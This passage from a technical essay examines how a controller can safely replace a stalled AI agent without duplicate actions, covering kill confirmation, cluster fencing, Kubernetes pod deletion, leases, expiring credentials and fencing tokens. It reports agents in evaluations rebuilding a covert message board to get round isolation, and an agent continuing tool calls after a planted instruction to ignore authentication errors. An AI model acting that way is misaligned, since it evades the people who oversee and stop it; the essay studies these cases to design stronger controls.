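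Cancelling a LangGraph run left no harmful effects in any of these 18 runs, even though Khan had found late effects in LangGraph. The likely reason is that Khan cancelled while a tool was still working. Zhan and colleagues found that agents in their workflows had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful effects by the time of the alert, so cancellation seldom had to stop a tool already at work. They also used a later version of LangGraph, 1.2.16. A controller that replaces a stuck agent is closer to Khan's case, since an agent often looks stuck because a tool call is taking a long time.

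A stop command also doesn't affect runs that start later. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a shared package repository as a message board. Zhan and colleagues report that the experiments were halted and the repository wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another board.

### When the agent itself reports that it has stopped

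The controller could ask A directly instead of reading a status field, and A might answer, "I have stopped working on invoice 4471." This answer is weak evidence that A has stopped, even if A is well-behaved.

A replaced agent must still be running to write that it has stopped. Its statement describes its plans at that moment, and a retry, a new message or a restart from saved state can start it again.

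The model also lacks most of the relevant information. It works from the text that the runtime gives it, which doesn't include the worker threads, queues or jobs that A set up earlier unless somebody has added them. If the runtime reports that the payment call was cancelled, the model will probably repeat that, and the controller then gets the same unreliable report twice. Language models also make mistakes about information they do have, as with the second payment to Alex.

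And even if the statement is true of A's process, a payment request that A sent earlier may still be in a queue.

A's answer is more useful when it includes something the controller can check. If A replies that it sent $900 at 11:58 under the key "invoice-4471", the controller can look up that key at the payment service. Finding the payment there confirms that A paid, but failing to find it doesn't prove that A didn't.

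## Forcing the old agent to end, and proving that it ended

A controller that suspects A has stopped can make that true by killing A. It must order the kill, wait until something other than A confirms that A has ended, and only then start B.

### Computers that halt when they fail

A lot of the theory of fault tolerance assumes computers that stop cleanly. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a design method on processors that halt after any internal failure, before the failure has a visible effect. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, lists what a fail-stop processor has to provide:

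- It halts instead of making an error that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can find out that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure, and any other processor can read it.

That is most of what B needs, since B could read how far A got and carry on from there. But Schneider points out that real processors have none of these properties, so he builds an approximation out of several ordinary computers. To tolerate one fault, two computers run the same program and three keep copies of its storage. Each time the program writes something, the storage computers compare the requests from the two program computers. If the requests differ, or one is missing, the storage computers set a flag called "failed", signal both program computers to halt, and accept no more writes from them.

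A faulty processor might ignore the order to halt. The design still works, because other processors can see the program's work only in the storage, which now refuses the old processor's writes. So even here the guarantee comes from that refusal, and the halt is almost unnecessary.

This doesn't carry over well to agent A. Two runs of the same language model often produce different text, so the comparison would keep halting a healthy agent. A also sends its payment requests directly to the payment service, which doesn't check the flag.

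### Cutting the power

Server clusters can force the halt from outside. Engineers call this STONITH, for "shoot the other node in the head". It has been folklore since about the 1970s, according to Leners, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network*. Suppose two servers share a disk, and the standby stops hearing from the active one:

1. The standby tells a remote-controlled power switch to turn off the active server. This works even if that server's operating system has frozen.
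2. It waits until the power switch reports that the server is off.
3. It takes over the disk and starts the work.

If the report never comes, the standby doesn't take over, even if the active server is dead. Some power switches are built into the server and share its electricity supply, so they stop responding when the supply fails. The standby can't distinguish that from a broken network, so it has to wait for a person to check.

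If two servers are healthy but the network between them breaks, each may try to shut the other down. Clusters commonly prevent this by letting only the side with a majority of servers shut down the other, or by making one side wait before it tries.

Power fencing would certainly stop A from sending anything new. But if A shares the machine with 30 other agents, they all lose their work too, including every time the controller wrongly suspects A.

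### Killing as little as possible

Leners and colleagues write that it is easy to build a failure detector with any two of speed, reliability and low disruption if you give up the third. They built Falcon to provide all three inside a data centre. It places monitors, called spies, at four layers of the system. One part of each spy runs inside its layer and checks whether that layer is still working, and another part runs one layer below, where it can kill the layer being monitored.

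| Layer | How Falcon kills it | What counts as confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The operating system sends it a kill signal | The process has left the process table, which Falcon checks every 5 milliseconds |
| Operating system in a virtual machine | The hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, stops running it | The hypervisor reports that it has stopped |
| Hypervisor and its machine | The network switch shuts the machine's port | The port is shut |
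| Network switch | Falcon can't kill it | None, so Falcon waits |

A spy's kill function returns only after the kill is confirmed, as a handover requires. If a spy dies together with its layer, the spy below detects that. Falcon also has a long timeout, 5 minutes in the tests, for failures that every spy misses. When it runs out, Falcon tries to kill the application, and if it gets no confirmation within about 3 seconds, it tries to kill the next layer down.

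"Killing" a hypervisor disconnects its machine from the network but leaves it switched on. That is enough to stop A from paying the invoice, as long as the machine has no other connection. Falcon assumes that each machine has only one network connection, so A could keep paying through a second cable.

Leners and colleagues measured how quickly Falcon detected seven kinds of artificial failure. Median times ranged from 75.5 milliseconds, when the spy inside the application reported the fault, to 369 milliseconds for an application crash, where much of the delay was Java shutting down. Hung or crashed operating systems took about 200 milliseconds to detect. Conventional detectors, set to ping every 5 seconds, typically took several seconds. The tests used a version of Falcon that detects failures without killing anything, so the times exclude a kill and its confirmation. In two further tests,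 part of Falcon crashed together with its target, and only the long timeout detected the failure.

Spies also avoid some false suspicions. When the controller relied on heartbeats, A's 4-minute search through old invoices led to a double payment. A spy inside A's runtime could detect that the program was alive and a tool was running. In the tests, a hung system call didn't cause a kill, but Falcon killed healthy targets in two of the seven situations that involved only slowness. It did so when virtual machines competed for memory and, in 4 of 15 runs, when a flood of traffic filled the network. Those kills waste work, but they can't make the report false. An agent stuck in a loop would still count as up, as it does with heartbeats from a separate thread, unless somebody had written a test for progress.

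When Falcon can't reach the switch next to its target, it can neither kill the target nor confirm that it has stopped, so it waits for the network to recover. Leners and colleagues think this is acceptable because a partition in a data centre probably disrupts most services anyway. This is less convincing for A, whose payment service is on the internet, because A may still be able to reach it and make payments while B waits.

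They also sketch an alternative in which the controller's side sends heartbeats to the switch, and the switch disconnects A's machine if the heartbeats stop arriving. A controller that loses contact then only has to wait until the switch must have disconnected the machine. The controller relies on this time limit in place of the missing confirmation, so the switch must keep time properly.

*Taming uncertainty in distributed systems with help from the network* (Leners et al., 2015) describes a later system, Albatross, that cuts processes off without killing them. Before it reports a process as disconnected, Albatross sets network rules that block the process's traffic to the working processes. Agent A could keep running for a week behind such rules. The rules protect only processes inside the system, so someone would have to add a rule to block traffic to an outside payment service.

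### Ending everything A runs on one machine

Few controllers have spies at four layers, but anyone who owns A's machine can use the same levels by hand. On a Linux server they look like this:

| What the controller ends | What counts as confirmation | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A's main process | It has left the process table | Programs that it started |
| Its process group | No live process has the group's number | A program that moved to a group of its own |
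| Its container | The operating system counts no live processes in it | Programs that A started outside the container |
| Its virtual machine | The hypervisor lists it as off | Work on other machines, and saved copies of this one |
| The physical machine | The power switch reports that it is off | Work on other machines, and anything that starts again with the power |

Suppose A's payment tool is a separate program. The controller kills A's runtime at 12:10 and confirms that its process is gone. The tool is still running, because killing a Linux process doesn't normally kill the programs it started, and at 12:11 the tool sends the payment request. Killing the runtime's process group would have stopped the tool too, unless the tool had started its own group, as programs meant to run in the background often do. Ending the container stops the tool in either case, because a program that changes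 groups stays in its container.

A can still have work outside its container. Some coding agents can give orders to the container software itself, and such an agent can start a second container next to its own. (Jobs on other machines and timers that act later need their own treatment.)

A process can ignore a termination signal, SIGTERM, but not a kill signal, SIGKILL. Even with SIGKILL, the command's success confirms only that the operating system accepted the signal. A process that is waiting for a faulty network disk may stay in the process table until the wait ends. It will run no more of its own instructions, but the write it was waiting for may still complete. A dead process can also stay in the table as a "zombie" until its parent program collects its exit status. Zombies run no code, so a check that counts them as alive delays B needlessly.

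Many servers have a supervisor program that restarts any program that stops. Falcon treats a restarted program as a new instance and reports the original as down, which is correct but doesn't help much if the new instance loads A's saved state and continues work on the invoice. The controller should disable the restart before it kills A, and the confirmation should include a check that it is still disabled.

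Lu recommends that an independent verifier check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions, using criteria and records that neither the agent nor the shutdown software can change. In an emergency, Lu would stop the agent first and verify afterwards. A handover can follow the same order, but B has to wait for the result.

### The request that has already left

None of these levels recalls a payment request that is already on its way. What a kill does to the request depends on how far the request has got:

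| Where the request is | If the controller kills A's process | If it cuts the machine's power |
|---|---|---|
| In A's memory | A never sends it | A never sends it |
| In the operating system's send buffer | It may still go out | It is lost |
| On the network or in the payment service's queue | The service may still pay | The service may still pay |

The middle row is easy to overlook. A's request can leave the machine after A's process has died, because Linux usually closes a dead process's connections normally, which includes sending any data left in the buffers.

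A confirmed kill shortens the wait. In the earlier example, most of the 255 seconds allowed for the possibility that A was alive but stalled. Once A is dead and its machine's buffers are empty, only the network delay of up to 5 seconds remains, after which the request has either reached the payment service or disappeared. This again assumes that nothing along the way queues or retries the request, and it doesn't cover a queue inside the payment service. If the service accepts requests at noon but processes them at five, confirming within milliseconds that A is dead doesn't establish whether the supplier will get $900.

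Killing A can also destroy the best record of what it did. If the reply "paid" was only in A's memory, it is lost. Schneider's surviving storage would help, because if A's runtime writes "about to pay, key invoice-4471" to a disk on another machine before sending the request, B at least knows what to look up.

### What Kubernetes waits for

Kubernetes is software that runs containers on a cluster of machines called nodes. It starts containers in small groups called pods. On each node, a program called the kubelet starts and stops the pods, and a central API server keeps the cluster's records.

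A StatefulSet is a set of pods with fixed names and, usually, storage of their own. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* explains that at most one pod with a given name should run at any time. Suppose A is the pod "invoices-0", and its node loses contact with the cluster at noon:

1. The kubelet can't renew the node's lease, and after a grace period Kubernetes marks the node as not ready.
2. After another 5 minutes, by default, Kubernetes tries to delete the node's pods. The order can't reach the kubelet, so A's pod stays in the state "Terminating".
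3. Kubernetes doesn't start a new "invoices-0", because the old one still has the name.

The pod can stay like this forever, delaying the invoice, because Kubernetes cannot confirm that A has stopped. Kubernetes frees the name when the kubelet comes back and kills the pod, when somebody deletes the node's record, or when a user force deletes the pod. The Kubernetes documentation recommends waiting for the kubelet if the network is at fault, and deleting the node's record only if the node is confirmed dead.

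The rule applies to StatefulSets but not to Deployments, the usual way to run interchangeable pods. With a Deployment, Kubernetes creates a replacement once it has marked the old pod for deletion, even though the old pod may still be running on the lost node. A company that runs its invoice agent as a Deployment is therefore relying, perhaps without realising it, on a timeout of a few minutes rather than on confirmation that the old agent has stopped.

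Force deletion removes the pod's record immediately, without waiting for the kubelet to confirm that the pod has stopped. Kubernetes treats the command as the user's assertion that the pod will never again contact the other pods in its set. If the assertion is wrong, two pods with the same name run at the same time. The hosting company SysEleven notes in its documentation that the deleted pods' containers keep running on the broken node, but adds that this mostly won't matter because the machine will soon be deleted too. HPE's *Recreate StatefulSet Pods on Another Node* warns of data corruption if the node is still running.

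Even a correct assertion may not prevent a second payment of the invoice, because A could permanently lose contact with the other pods and still reach the payment service. If somebody force deletes A's pod at 12:07, B starts under the same name and pays the invoice at 12:08, and A can pay it again at 12:10 from a node that the rest of the cluster can't reach.

The wait is longer when a pod uses a disk attached to its node, because Kubernetes waits 6 minutes before it detaches the disk by force, even after a force deletion. Kubernetes' *KEP-2268* (2019), a design proposal that became a stable feature in 2023, lets an operator skip this wait by putting a mark called the out-of-service taint on the node. Kubernetes then force deletes the node's pods (except any set to tolerate the taint), detaches their disks immediately, and starts replacements elsewhere.

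Before applying the taint, the operator must verify that the node is shut down or has failed beyond recovery, and isn't restarting. After the node recovers, the operator has to remove the taint by hand. Applying it to a healthy node that the cluster can still reach does little harm, because the kubelet receives the order and stops the pods properly. Applying it to a running node that has only lost its network connection is dangerous, because the cluster can't distinguish that node from one without power, and the taint removes the 6-minute wait that might have hidden the mistake.

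The proposal excludes network partitions because Kubernetes cannot determine whether detaching a disk is safe during one. The designers considered having Kubernetes switch nodes off itself, but the commands vary by environment, and they judged the feature too intrusive to build in. An operator with a power switch can still turn a node off. Kubernetes (2022) allows a program to apply the taint automatically if it can establish that the node is shut down and no longer exchanging data with its storage, which amounts to power fencing with confirmation.

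With that confirmation, B can start without any risk that A will send a new request. But a request that A sent at 11:59 can still be waiting at the payment service.

### When somebody else owns the machine

If A runs on another company's servers, the controller can't read the process table or cut the power. It can ask the host to end A, but it then has to rely on whatever evidence the host provides that A has ended.

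A signed receipt such as "session terminated at 12:03" shows that the host made this statement and that nobody has altered it. Whether the statement is true depends on the host's records and on what the host means by "terminated". Even a true receipt may cover only A's process, so Zhu and Wang propose signed statements that also specify which epoch the provider now refuses, how far in its log it has checked, what work is still open, and which messages it has exchanged with other providers. An ordinary receipt is still useful in a dispute. If A makes a payment at 12:20, the company can show the host its signed statement that the session terminated at 12:03.

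Remote attestation reduces the need to trust the host. A security chip in the host's machine holds a signing key that software can't extract. The controller sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with fingerprints of the software the machine has loaded. The controller checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with those it expects. The random number stops the host from replaying an old answer.

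This shows which software the machine loaded, but the fingerprints can be the same whether or not A is running. To provide evidence that A has stopped, the attested software has to keep track of A. For example, it could be a runtime whose code the controller's owner has read, and which signs "ended" only after it has killed all of A's processes and disabled restarts. The signed answer is then good evidence about A on that machine, as long as the code has no bugs and the chip is sound.

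A proof of secure erasure needs no special chip. Perito and Tsudik proposed it in 2010 for small embedded devices. The verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, and the device then has to return the data. If it secretly keeps $s$ bits of its old contents, it has no room for $s$ bits of the new data and has to guess them, so it succeeds with probability at most

$$2^{-s}.$$

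To keep a 128-bit access key, for example, the device would have to guess 128 random bits. The device can return a short code computed from all the data instead of returning the data. The key for computing the code is sent last, so the device can't compute the code as the data arrive and discard them along the way.

The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has, and the device must get no outside help during the test. Both conditions are reasonable for a sensor on a workbench. But a server in somebody else's data centre may have disks that the verifier doesn't know about, and it has a network connection. Filling 10 terabytes at 10 gigabits per second would also take more than two hours and erase every other customer's data on the machine.

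None of this evidence rules out a copy of A elsewhere. If the host has already copied A's saved state to a second machine, the first machine can still produce an honest receipt, a valid attestation and a perfect proof of erasure. The controller receives the same evidence as it would if there were no copy, and it can't ask the second machine for evidence because it doesn't know that there is one. Agents are easy to copy. A's saved state may be little more than the text of its conversation, a few files and a credential, and another machine with access to the same model could continue from there.

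A copy can pay the invoice only if it has a credential that the payment service accepts. This suggests that the security chip would be better used to create A's signing key and never let it out. A copy on another machine could then read the invoice and write a payment request, but couldn't sign it. Deleting the key would stop A and all its copies from signing anything new. But the request A signed at 11:59 would still have a valid signature, and a payment service that checks only the signature would pay it.

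## Authority that expires: leases and short-lived credentials

A payment service would refuse A's old request if its signature had an expiry time that had passed. An expiry time helps a controller that can't reach A's machine and doesn't trust its host. The controller gives A permission to act for one minute at a time, and to replace A, it stops renewing the permission.

### How a lease works

Engineers call a permission that expires a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time, and proposes it for workstations that keep copies of files from a shared server. When a workstation reads a file, the server sends the file with a lease of, say, 10 seconds. During those 10 seconds, the workstation can use its copy without asking the server again. After that, it has to extend the lease before using the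 copy.

If somebody else wants to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one doesn't respond, the server waits until that lease expires and then makes the change. It doesn't have to determine whether the workstation has crashed, is paused or has lost its connection.

With the invoice it would go like this:

1. A's runtime asks for a lease on the invoice, and the controller grants it 60 seconds.
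2. While A works, its runtime renews the lease every 20 seconds.
3. The controller decides to replace A and refuses any further renewal. If A is reachable, it can give up the lease early.
4. If A doesn't answer, the controller waits for the last lease to run out and then starts B.

The controller may crash and lose its record of which leases it has granted. Gray and Cheriton's server only needs to store the length of the longest lease it ever granted, because after a restart it can delay every change for that long. A controller that grants 60-second leases could likewise wait about a minute after a restart before reassigning any work.

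Short leases make handovers faster but need more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's model of their file server, a 10-second lease cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date by 90% compared with using no leases. Total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire, so longer leases would have reduced it very little. An agent's runtime can probably handle a renewal every 20 seconds, since a single model call often takes longer than that.

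### How long the controller has to wait

A and the controller each measure the lease on their own clock. The protocol tolerates lost and late messages, but *Leases*, emptysqua.re's review of the paper, points out that it needs all clocks to advance at the same speed, within a small known error.

Let $D$ be the length of the lease, and suppose each clock runs fast or slow by at most a fraction $r$. A counts its lease from the moment it *sent* the request.

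1. A's clock may run slow. In true time, A's lease therefore ends at most $D/(1-r)$ after A sent the request.
2. The controller grants the lease after A sent the request. So the lease is certainly over $D/(1-r)$ after the grant.
3. The controller's clock may run fast, so it has to count a little more than that to be sure that enough true time has passed.

On its own clock, the controller must wait

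$$D\,\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

from the last grant or renewal. For a 60-second lease and clocks that are off by at most 1%, this is $60 \times 1.01/0.99$, or about 61.2 seconds. An error of 1% is very pessimistic. Ordinary quartz clocks drift by about 20 parts per million, and the extra wait would then be 2.4 milliseconds instead of 1.2 seconds.

A counts from when it sent the request so that a delayed reply can't extend its lease. If it counted from when the reply arrived, and the reply spent five minutes in a queue, A would start a new 60-second lease long after the controller had given the invoice to B. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the workstation instead shortens the lease by the time the message takes to arrive, plus an allowance for clock error. Counting from the request avoids having to estimate that delay.

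A may also have sent the payment request in the last moment of its lease. If requests take at most $\delta$ to arrive, the wait becomes

$$\left(\frac{D}{1-r}+\delta\right)(1+r).$$

With a delay of up to 5 seconds, that comes to about 66.3 seconds, compared with 255 seconds when the controller relied on silence alone. With a lease, A can stall for any length of time, as long as it checks the lease before it pays.

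### A pause can outlast the lease

That proviso is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose A's runtime renews the lease from the same loop that calls the model, and checks the lease only at the beginning of each step:

| Time | A | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | renews its lease | grants 60 seconds |
| 12:00:05 | finds 55 seconds left and asks the model what to do next | |
| 12:01:00 | is still waiting for the model when the lease expires | |
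| 12:01:07 | is still waiting | gives the invoice to B, which pays |
| 12:01:35 | gets the model's answer and pays $900 | |

Agents are especially prone to this because minutes can pass between deciding to start a step and acting on its result. A model call can take that long, and so can a tool that searches old invoices before it pays. A's runtime should therefore check the lease again after the model call returns, and the payment tool should check it immediately before sending the request.

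This fixes the timeline above, but A can still pause between the last check and the payment. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) reports that the database HBase used to have this bug. It describes programs that stop while they reclaim unused memory, usually briefly but sometimes for several minutes. A slow disk or a busy processor can also delay a program. Adding another check doesn't help, because the pause can come right after it.

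The network can do the same thing. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which packets took about 90 seconds to arrive. If A's payment request took that long, it would arrive well after the 66.3 seconds.

If $p$ is the longest possible pause between the last check and sending the request, the controller has to add $p$ to $\delta$ in the formula. Without a limit on $p$, no wait is long enough, so the impossibility argument still applies to a lease that only A checks. Such a lease does shorten the dangerous period from the whole task to a few instructions, which may be good enough for reversible work.

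Clocks can also break the rule outright. On Linux, the usual clock for measuring intervals stops while the machine is suspended. If somebody suspends A's machine with 40 seconds left on the lease and wakes it on Thursday, A's runtime still finds 40 seconds left. (Linux has another clock that counts the suspended time, and a runtime should use that one.) A clock on the controller's side can jump forwards. Kleppmann shows how this breaks Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database that stores each lock on several servers and needs a majority of them. If the clock on one server jumps, the lock expires there too early, a second program gets a majority, and both programs believe they hold the lock. (Redlock's author published a rebuttal. Kleppmann conceded some good points but stood by his conclusions.)

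### Who should check the lease

The model shouldn't be responsible for enforcing its own lease. It has no clock and relies on text from the runtime, so a message such as "your lease has 40 seconds left" may be out of date when the model reads it. A model can also ignore the rule to stop when its lease expires. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) planted an instruction telling an agent to ignore all authentication errors and continue. When the only safeguards were inside the agent's software, the agent made 20 more successful tool calls after its authority had ended. When each tool call needed a valid credential, the model still tried to continue, but all 10 of its attempts failed.

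Even if A's runtime checks the lease correctly, A can pause between the check and the request. The payment service is a better place to check the lease because it does so when the request arrives. It will refuse a request that arrives after the lease expires, whether A paused for an hour or the request spent 90 seconds on the network.

In practice, this means putting the expiry time in A's credential. The controller and the payment service now have to agree on the time of day, and not just on how long a minute is. If the credential expires at 12:01:00 and the two clocks never differ by more than a second, the controller can start B once its own clock shows 12:01:01. (Fencing tokens, which let the service refuse an outdated owner without consulting a clock, remove this dependence as well.)

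Zhu and Wang (2026) add in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that expiry doesn't undo an effect already on its way, and that the controller can't treat the money set aside for A as unspent just because time has passed.

### Short-lived and heartbeat-renewed credentials

An access token often lasts an hour, which is a long time to delay an invoice. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a design that gives each agent a token for one task, with a default lifetime of 5 minutes. An agent with a longer task renews the token before it expires, up to a fixed number of times. The controller has to make sure that the issuer has stopped these renewals before it starts timing the wait for the token to expire. If A renews at 12:00 and the issuer stops renewals at 12:01, A's token works until 12:05.

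*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* shortens this further. Its heartbeats run in the opposite direction from the ones described earlier, from the controller to the agent:

1. Every $\Delta_h$ seconds, the controller signs a short message containing the number of the current time interval.
2. To make a request, A signs a random number from the payment service together with the latest heartbeat.
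3. The service checks both signatures and refuses the request if the heartbeat is older than $W_{max}$. It needs only the controller's public key and its own clock for this.

To end A's authority, the controller stops sending heartbeats. It doesn't have to reach A or the payment service. If the controller's and the service's clocks differ by at most $\epsilon$, A can authenticate for at most

$$W_{max} + \Delta_h + \epsilon$$

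after that. Deochake recommends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, which gives 40 seconds plus the clock error. The longest time measured at those settings was 39.2 seconds. When the service's clock was 30 seconds slow, it rose to 70 seconds, while a clock that runs ahead makes the service refuse valid requests instead.

In a test with GPT-4o-mini, Deochake killed the program in charge of five agents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the next 44.7 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for almost an hour. With heartbeats, the agents made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none.

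Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, the usual standard for access tokens, by comparing a 40-second bound with an unrevoked token that lasts an hour. Compared with a 5-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The bound covers only authentication, not work that the service has accepted but not finished.

A lost heartbeat can stop a healthy agent. In Deochake's simulation, with 10% of heartbeats lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Giving agents three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%, but A could keep using those after the controller stopped, which would let it act for up to 30 seconds longer at the recommended settings. Wrong refusals do less harm than duplicate payments, because A can try again.

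A handover needs to end A's authority without affecting B's. Deochake proposes that the controller stop sending heartbeats to A while still sending them to the other agents. But in the published algorithm, every agent under one controller gets the same heartbeat, so A could use one that another agent passed on. In one of the suggested distribution methods, agents forward heartbeats to each other. Using a separate heartbeat key for each task would prevent A from using another agent's heartbeat.

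### What revoking a token ends

Why wait for a token to expire at all, when the controller can revoke it? OAuth has a standard for this, RFC 7009, under which a program sends a token to the server that issued it and asks the server to invalidate it. Zhu and Wang list what this leaves open. For the invoice, it looks roughly like this:

| What A has | After the issuer revokes A's access token |
|---|---|
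| The token, at a service that asks the issuer about every request | The service refuses A |
| The token, at a service that remembers an earlier answer or checks only the signature and date | A can keep using it until the stored answer or the token expires |
| A refresh token, which A can exchange for new access tokens | A may still be able to get a new one |
| A second token that A obtained with the first and gave to a helper | The helper may still be able to pay |
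| A job that the service has already accepted | The job may still run |

The refresh token is easy to miss. RFC 7009 lets the issuer decide whether revoking an access token also revokes the associated refresh token. The issuer also reports success for a token it doesn't recognise, so a controller gets the same reply whether it sends the right token or the wrong one.

Revocation and expiry work best together. Revocation usually ends A's access sooner, and expiry still ends it if the issuer or the payment service is unreachable. Neither affects the accepted job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends marking a revoked identity as "retired" instead of deleting it, to preserve the audit records, which B may need to find out what A did.

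### Counting actions instead of seconds

A minute is short for a person but long for a program. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares a revoked credential to an outdated value in a processor's cache. A computer with several processors has to stop them from using old copies of data, and a company has to stop its agents from using old permissions. Chip designers have several methods for this, and Parakhin works out how many unauthorised operations the equivalent methods would allow after a revocation. Here $v$ is the number of operations an agent performs per unit of time:

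| Method | Most operations after revocation | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| The authority notifies the agent | $v$ × network delay | 500 |
| The agent checks at intervals | $v$ × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| The credential expires | $v$ × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The credential allows $n$ operations | $n$ | 50 |

The simulated agent performed 100 operations per tick of an artificial clock. Its credential lasted 60 ticks in the third row and 50 operations in the fourth. The results match the formulas exactly because the agent worked at constant speed, so they confirm little beyond the arithmetic. In another simulation, with slower agents that delegated work to each other, the operation limit allowed slightly more unauthorised operations than the expiring credential (32.3 against 29.9 on average).

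An operation limit is useful against an agent that is deleting thousands of records, but it doesn't help much with the invoice, where one operation is already too many. The limit also has no end date. If A pauses with one operation left, it can still perform that operation on Thursday, so the controller can't rely on waiting for A's authority to run out. For a handover, an operation limit should therefore supplement an expiry time, not replace it.

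### How Marcus recovers tasks

Marcus is an open-source program that hands out tasks from a shared board to many coding agents. According to Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System*, every task in progress has a lease, and its length depends on how far the task has got:

| Stage of the task | Lease | Extra time before recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No progress report yet | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
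| One progress report | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 25% to 75% done | 120 seconds | 30 seconds |
| More than 75% done | 60 seconds | 15 seconds |

The first lease is short so that Marcus quickly notices agents that fail to start, and the longest one protects work in the middle of a task. Agents don't send heartbeats. Any call to one of Marcus's tools extends the lease, as long as the call includes the agent's name. (An agent stuck in a loop of tool calls would also keep its lease, which may be why Marcus flags a task after five renewals and has a limit of ten.)

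Marcus checks for expired leases once a minute. To avoid false alarms, it takes back a task with an expired lease only if the agent has been silent for more than 1.5 times the median gap between its progress reports. For an agent that normally reports every 3 minutes, the threshold is 4.5 minutes.

In the documentation's example, an agent dies 55 seconds into a task. Marcus takes the task back at 175 seconds and gives it to a new agent 5 seconds later. Each agent works on its own branch, a separate line of changes in the version-control system Git, so the new agent can merge the first agent's saved work and continue from there.

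But Marcus's agents don't need to know about the leases. A doesn't stop when its lease expires, and nothing A holds becomes invalid, so the lease is only a timeout on Marcus's side. Suppose A has made one progress report and, going by its record, reports about every 25 seconds. At noon it starts the 4-minute search through old invoices. Its lease and the extra time run out at 12:02. The check against A's usual rhythm doesn't stop Marcus from reclaiming the task, because 2 minutes is much longer than 37.5 seconds. He takes it back by about 12:03, and B can start. At 12:04 A finishes its search and carries on.

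When A next reports progress, its lease is gone, so Marcus creates a new one. If B has already taken the task, which can happen within seconds, both agents are then working on it. The documentation's worst case, that the task appears unassigned for a short time, holds only if A returns before another agent takes the task. Marcus's *Orphan Task Recovery (Safety Net)* describes a second monitor that compares Marcus's records with the board every 30 seconds and deletes assignments that conflict with the board, but this corrects only the records and doesn't stop A.

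For coding, this is mostly fine. A and B work on separate branches, so they don't overwrite each other's files, and the duplicate work wastes some computing time and perhaps leads to an awkward merge. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that prevent damage, and Marcus's leases are the first kind. Payments, unlike code on a branch, take effect without anyone merging them, so with the same settings the supplier could get $900 from B at 12:03 and another $900 from A at 12:04.

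## Refusing the old agent's requests at the resource

A's payment at 12:04 goes through because nothing in the request shows that A no longer owns the invoice. If every payment request carried its sender's epoch, 7 for A and 8 for B, the payment service could refuse A's request however late it arrived. Engineers call a number used this way a fencing token.

### The algorithm and its proof

For each task, the service stores one number, $E$, the highest epoch it has seen. It handles two kinds of message:

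- *Install epoch $n$*: set $E$ to the larger of $E$ and $n$, save it to disk, and confirm.
- *Pay, from epoch $e$*: if $e < E$, refuse. Otherwise set $E$ to $e$ and record the payment.

The service handles each message in one atomic step, so it can't start on another message about the same invoice until it finishes the first. In a database, this step could be a transaction that locks the invoice's row.

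Once the service has installed epoch 8, it accepts no request from epoch 7:

1. Both kinds of message either raise $E$ or leave it alone, so $E$ never decreases.
2. Let $b$ be the log entry at which the service installs epoch 8. From $b$ on, $E \ge 8$.
3. If the service handles a request from epoch 7 after $b$, it compares 7 with a number that is at least 8, and refuses.
4. The service can't have made the comparison before $b$ and recorded the payment after it, because both happen in one step.

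So every payment $k$ that the service accepts under epoch 7 satisfies $k \prec b$, which is the guarantee a handover needs. The proof doesn't depend on pauses, network delays or clock errors, but it does require three other assumptions, each of which can fail.

The service has to compare the epochs and record the payment in one atomic step. Otherwise, it could compare the epochs, install epoch 8 for the controller, and then record A's payment under a retired epoch.

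$E$ also has to survive crashes and repairs. A service that stores it only in memory loses the fence when it restarts, and an administrator who restores yesterday's backup could bring back $E = 7$.

Finally, A must not be able to claim epoch 8. A language model that reads "current epoch is 8" in an error message may well put 8 in its next request. The controller should therefore sign the epoch into A's credential so A can't change it.

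### The gap before B's first write

The best-known example of fencing is Kleppmann's. Client 1 gets a lock with token 33, then pauses for so long that its lease expires. Client 2 gets the lock with token 34 and writes to the storage server. When client 1 resumes and sends its write, the server refuses it because the server has already processed a write with a higher token, 34.

The refusal depends on client 2 having written first. If client 1 resumes earlier, the highest token the server has seen is still 33, and it accepts the write. The same thing can happen to the invoice:

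| Time | What happens | $E$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 12:10:00 | The controller gives the invoice to B, with epoch 8 | 7 |
| 12:10:05 | B looks up the invoice and finds no payment | 7 |
| 12:10:20 | A resumes and pays $900 | 7 |
| 12:10:30 | B pays $900 | 8 |

The service followed the algorithm throughout, but nobody told it about epoch 8 until B paid.

The controller should therefore install epoch 8 itself and wait for the confirmation before letting B read anything. B's lookup is then conclusive, because either A's payment is already in the record or the service will refuse it. The lookup must include payments that the service has accepted but not finished, and it must not use an out-of-date copy of the database. If B looks first, A's payment can go through after the lookup but before the controller installs the epoch.

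If the confirmation gets lost, the controller can send the message again, since installing epoch 8 twice changes nothing. If the service is unreachable, the controller has to wait.

Raising the number only in the controller's own records doesn't stop A's request, as Zhu and Wang's test with a retired epoch showed.

### From Chubby to current lock services

Google's lock service, Chubby, had a version of this idea by 2006. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a sequencer, a short string that contains the lock's name, the mode in which the client holds it, and a generation number. The client attaches the sequencer to its requests, and a file server, for example, refuses a request whose sequencer is no longer valid.

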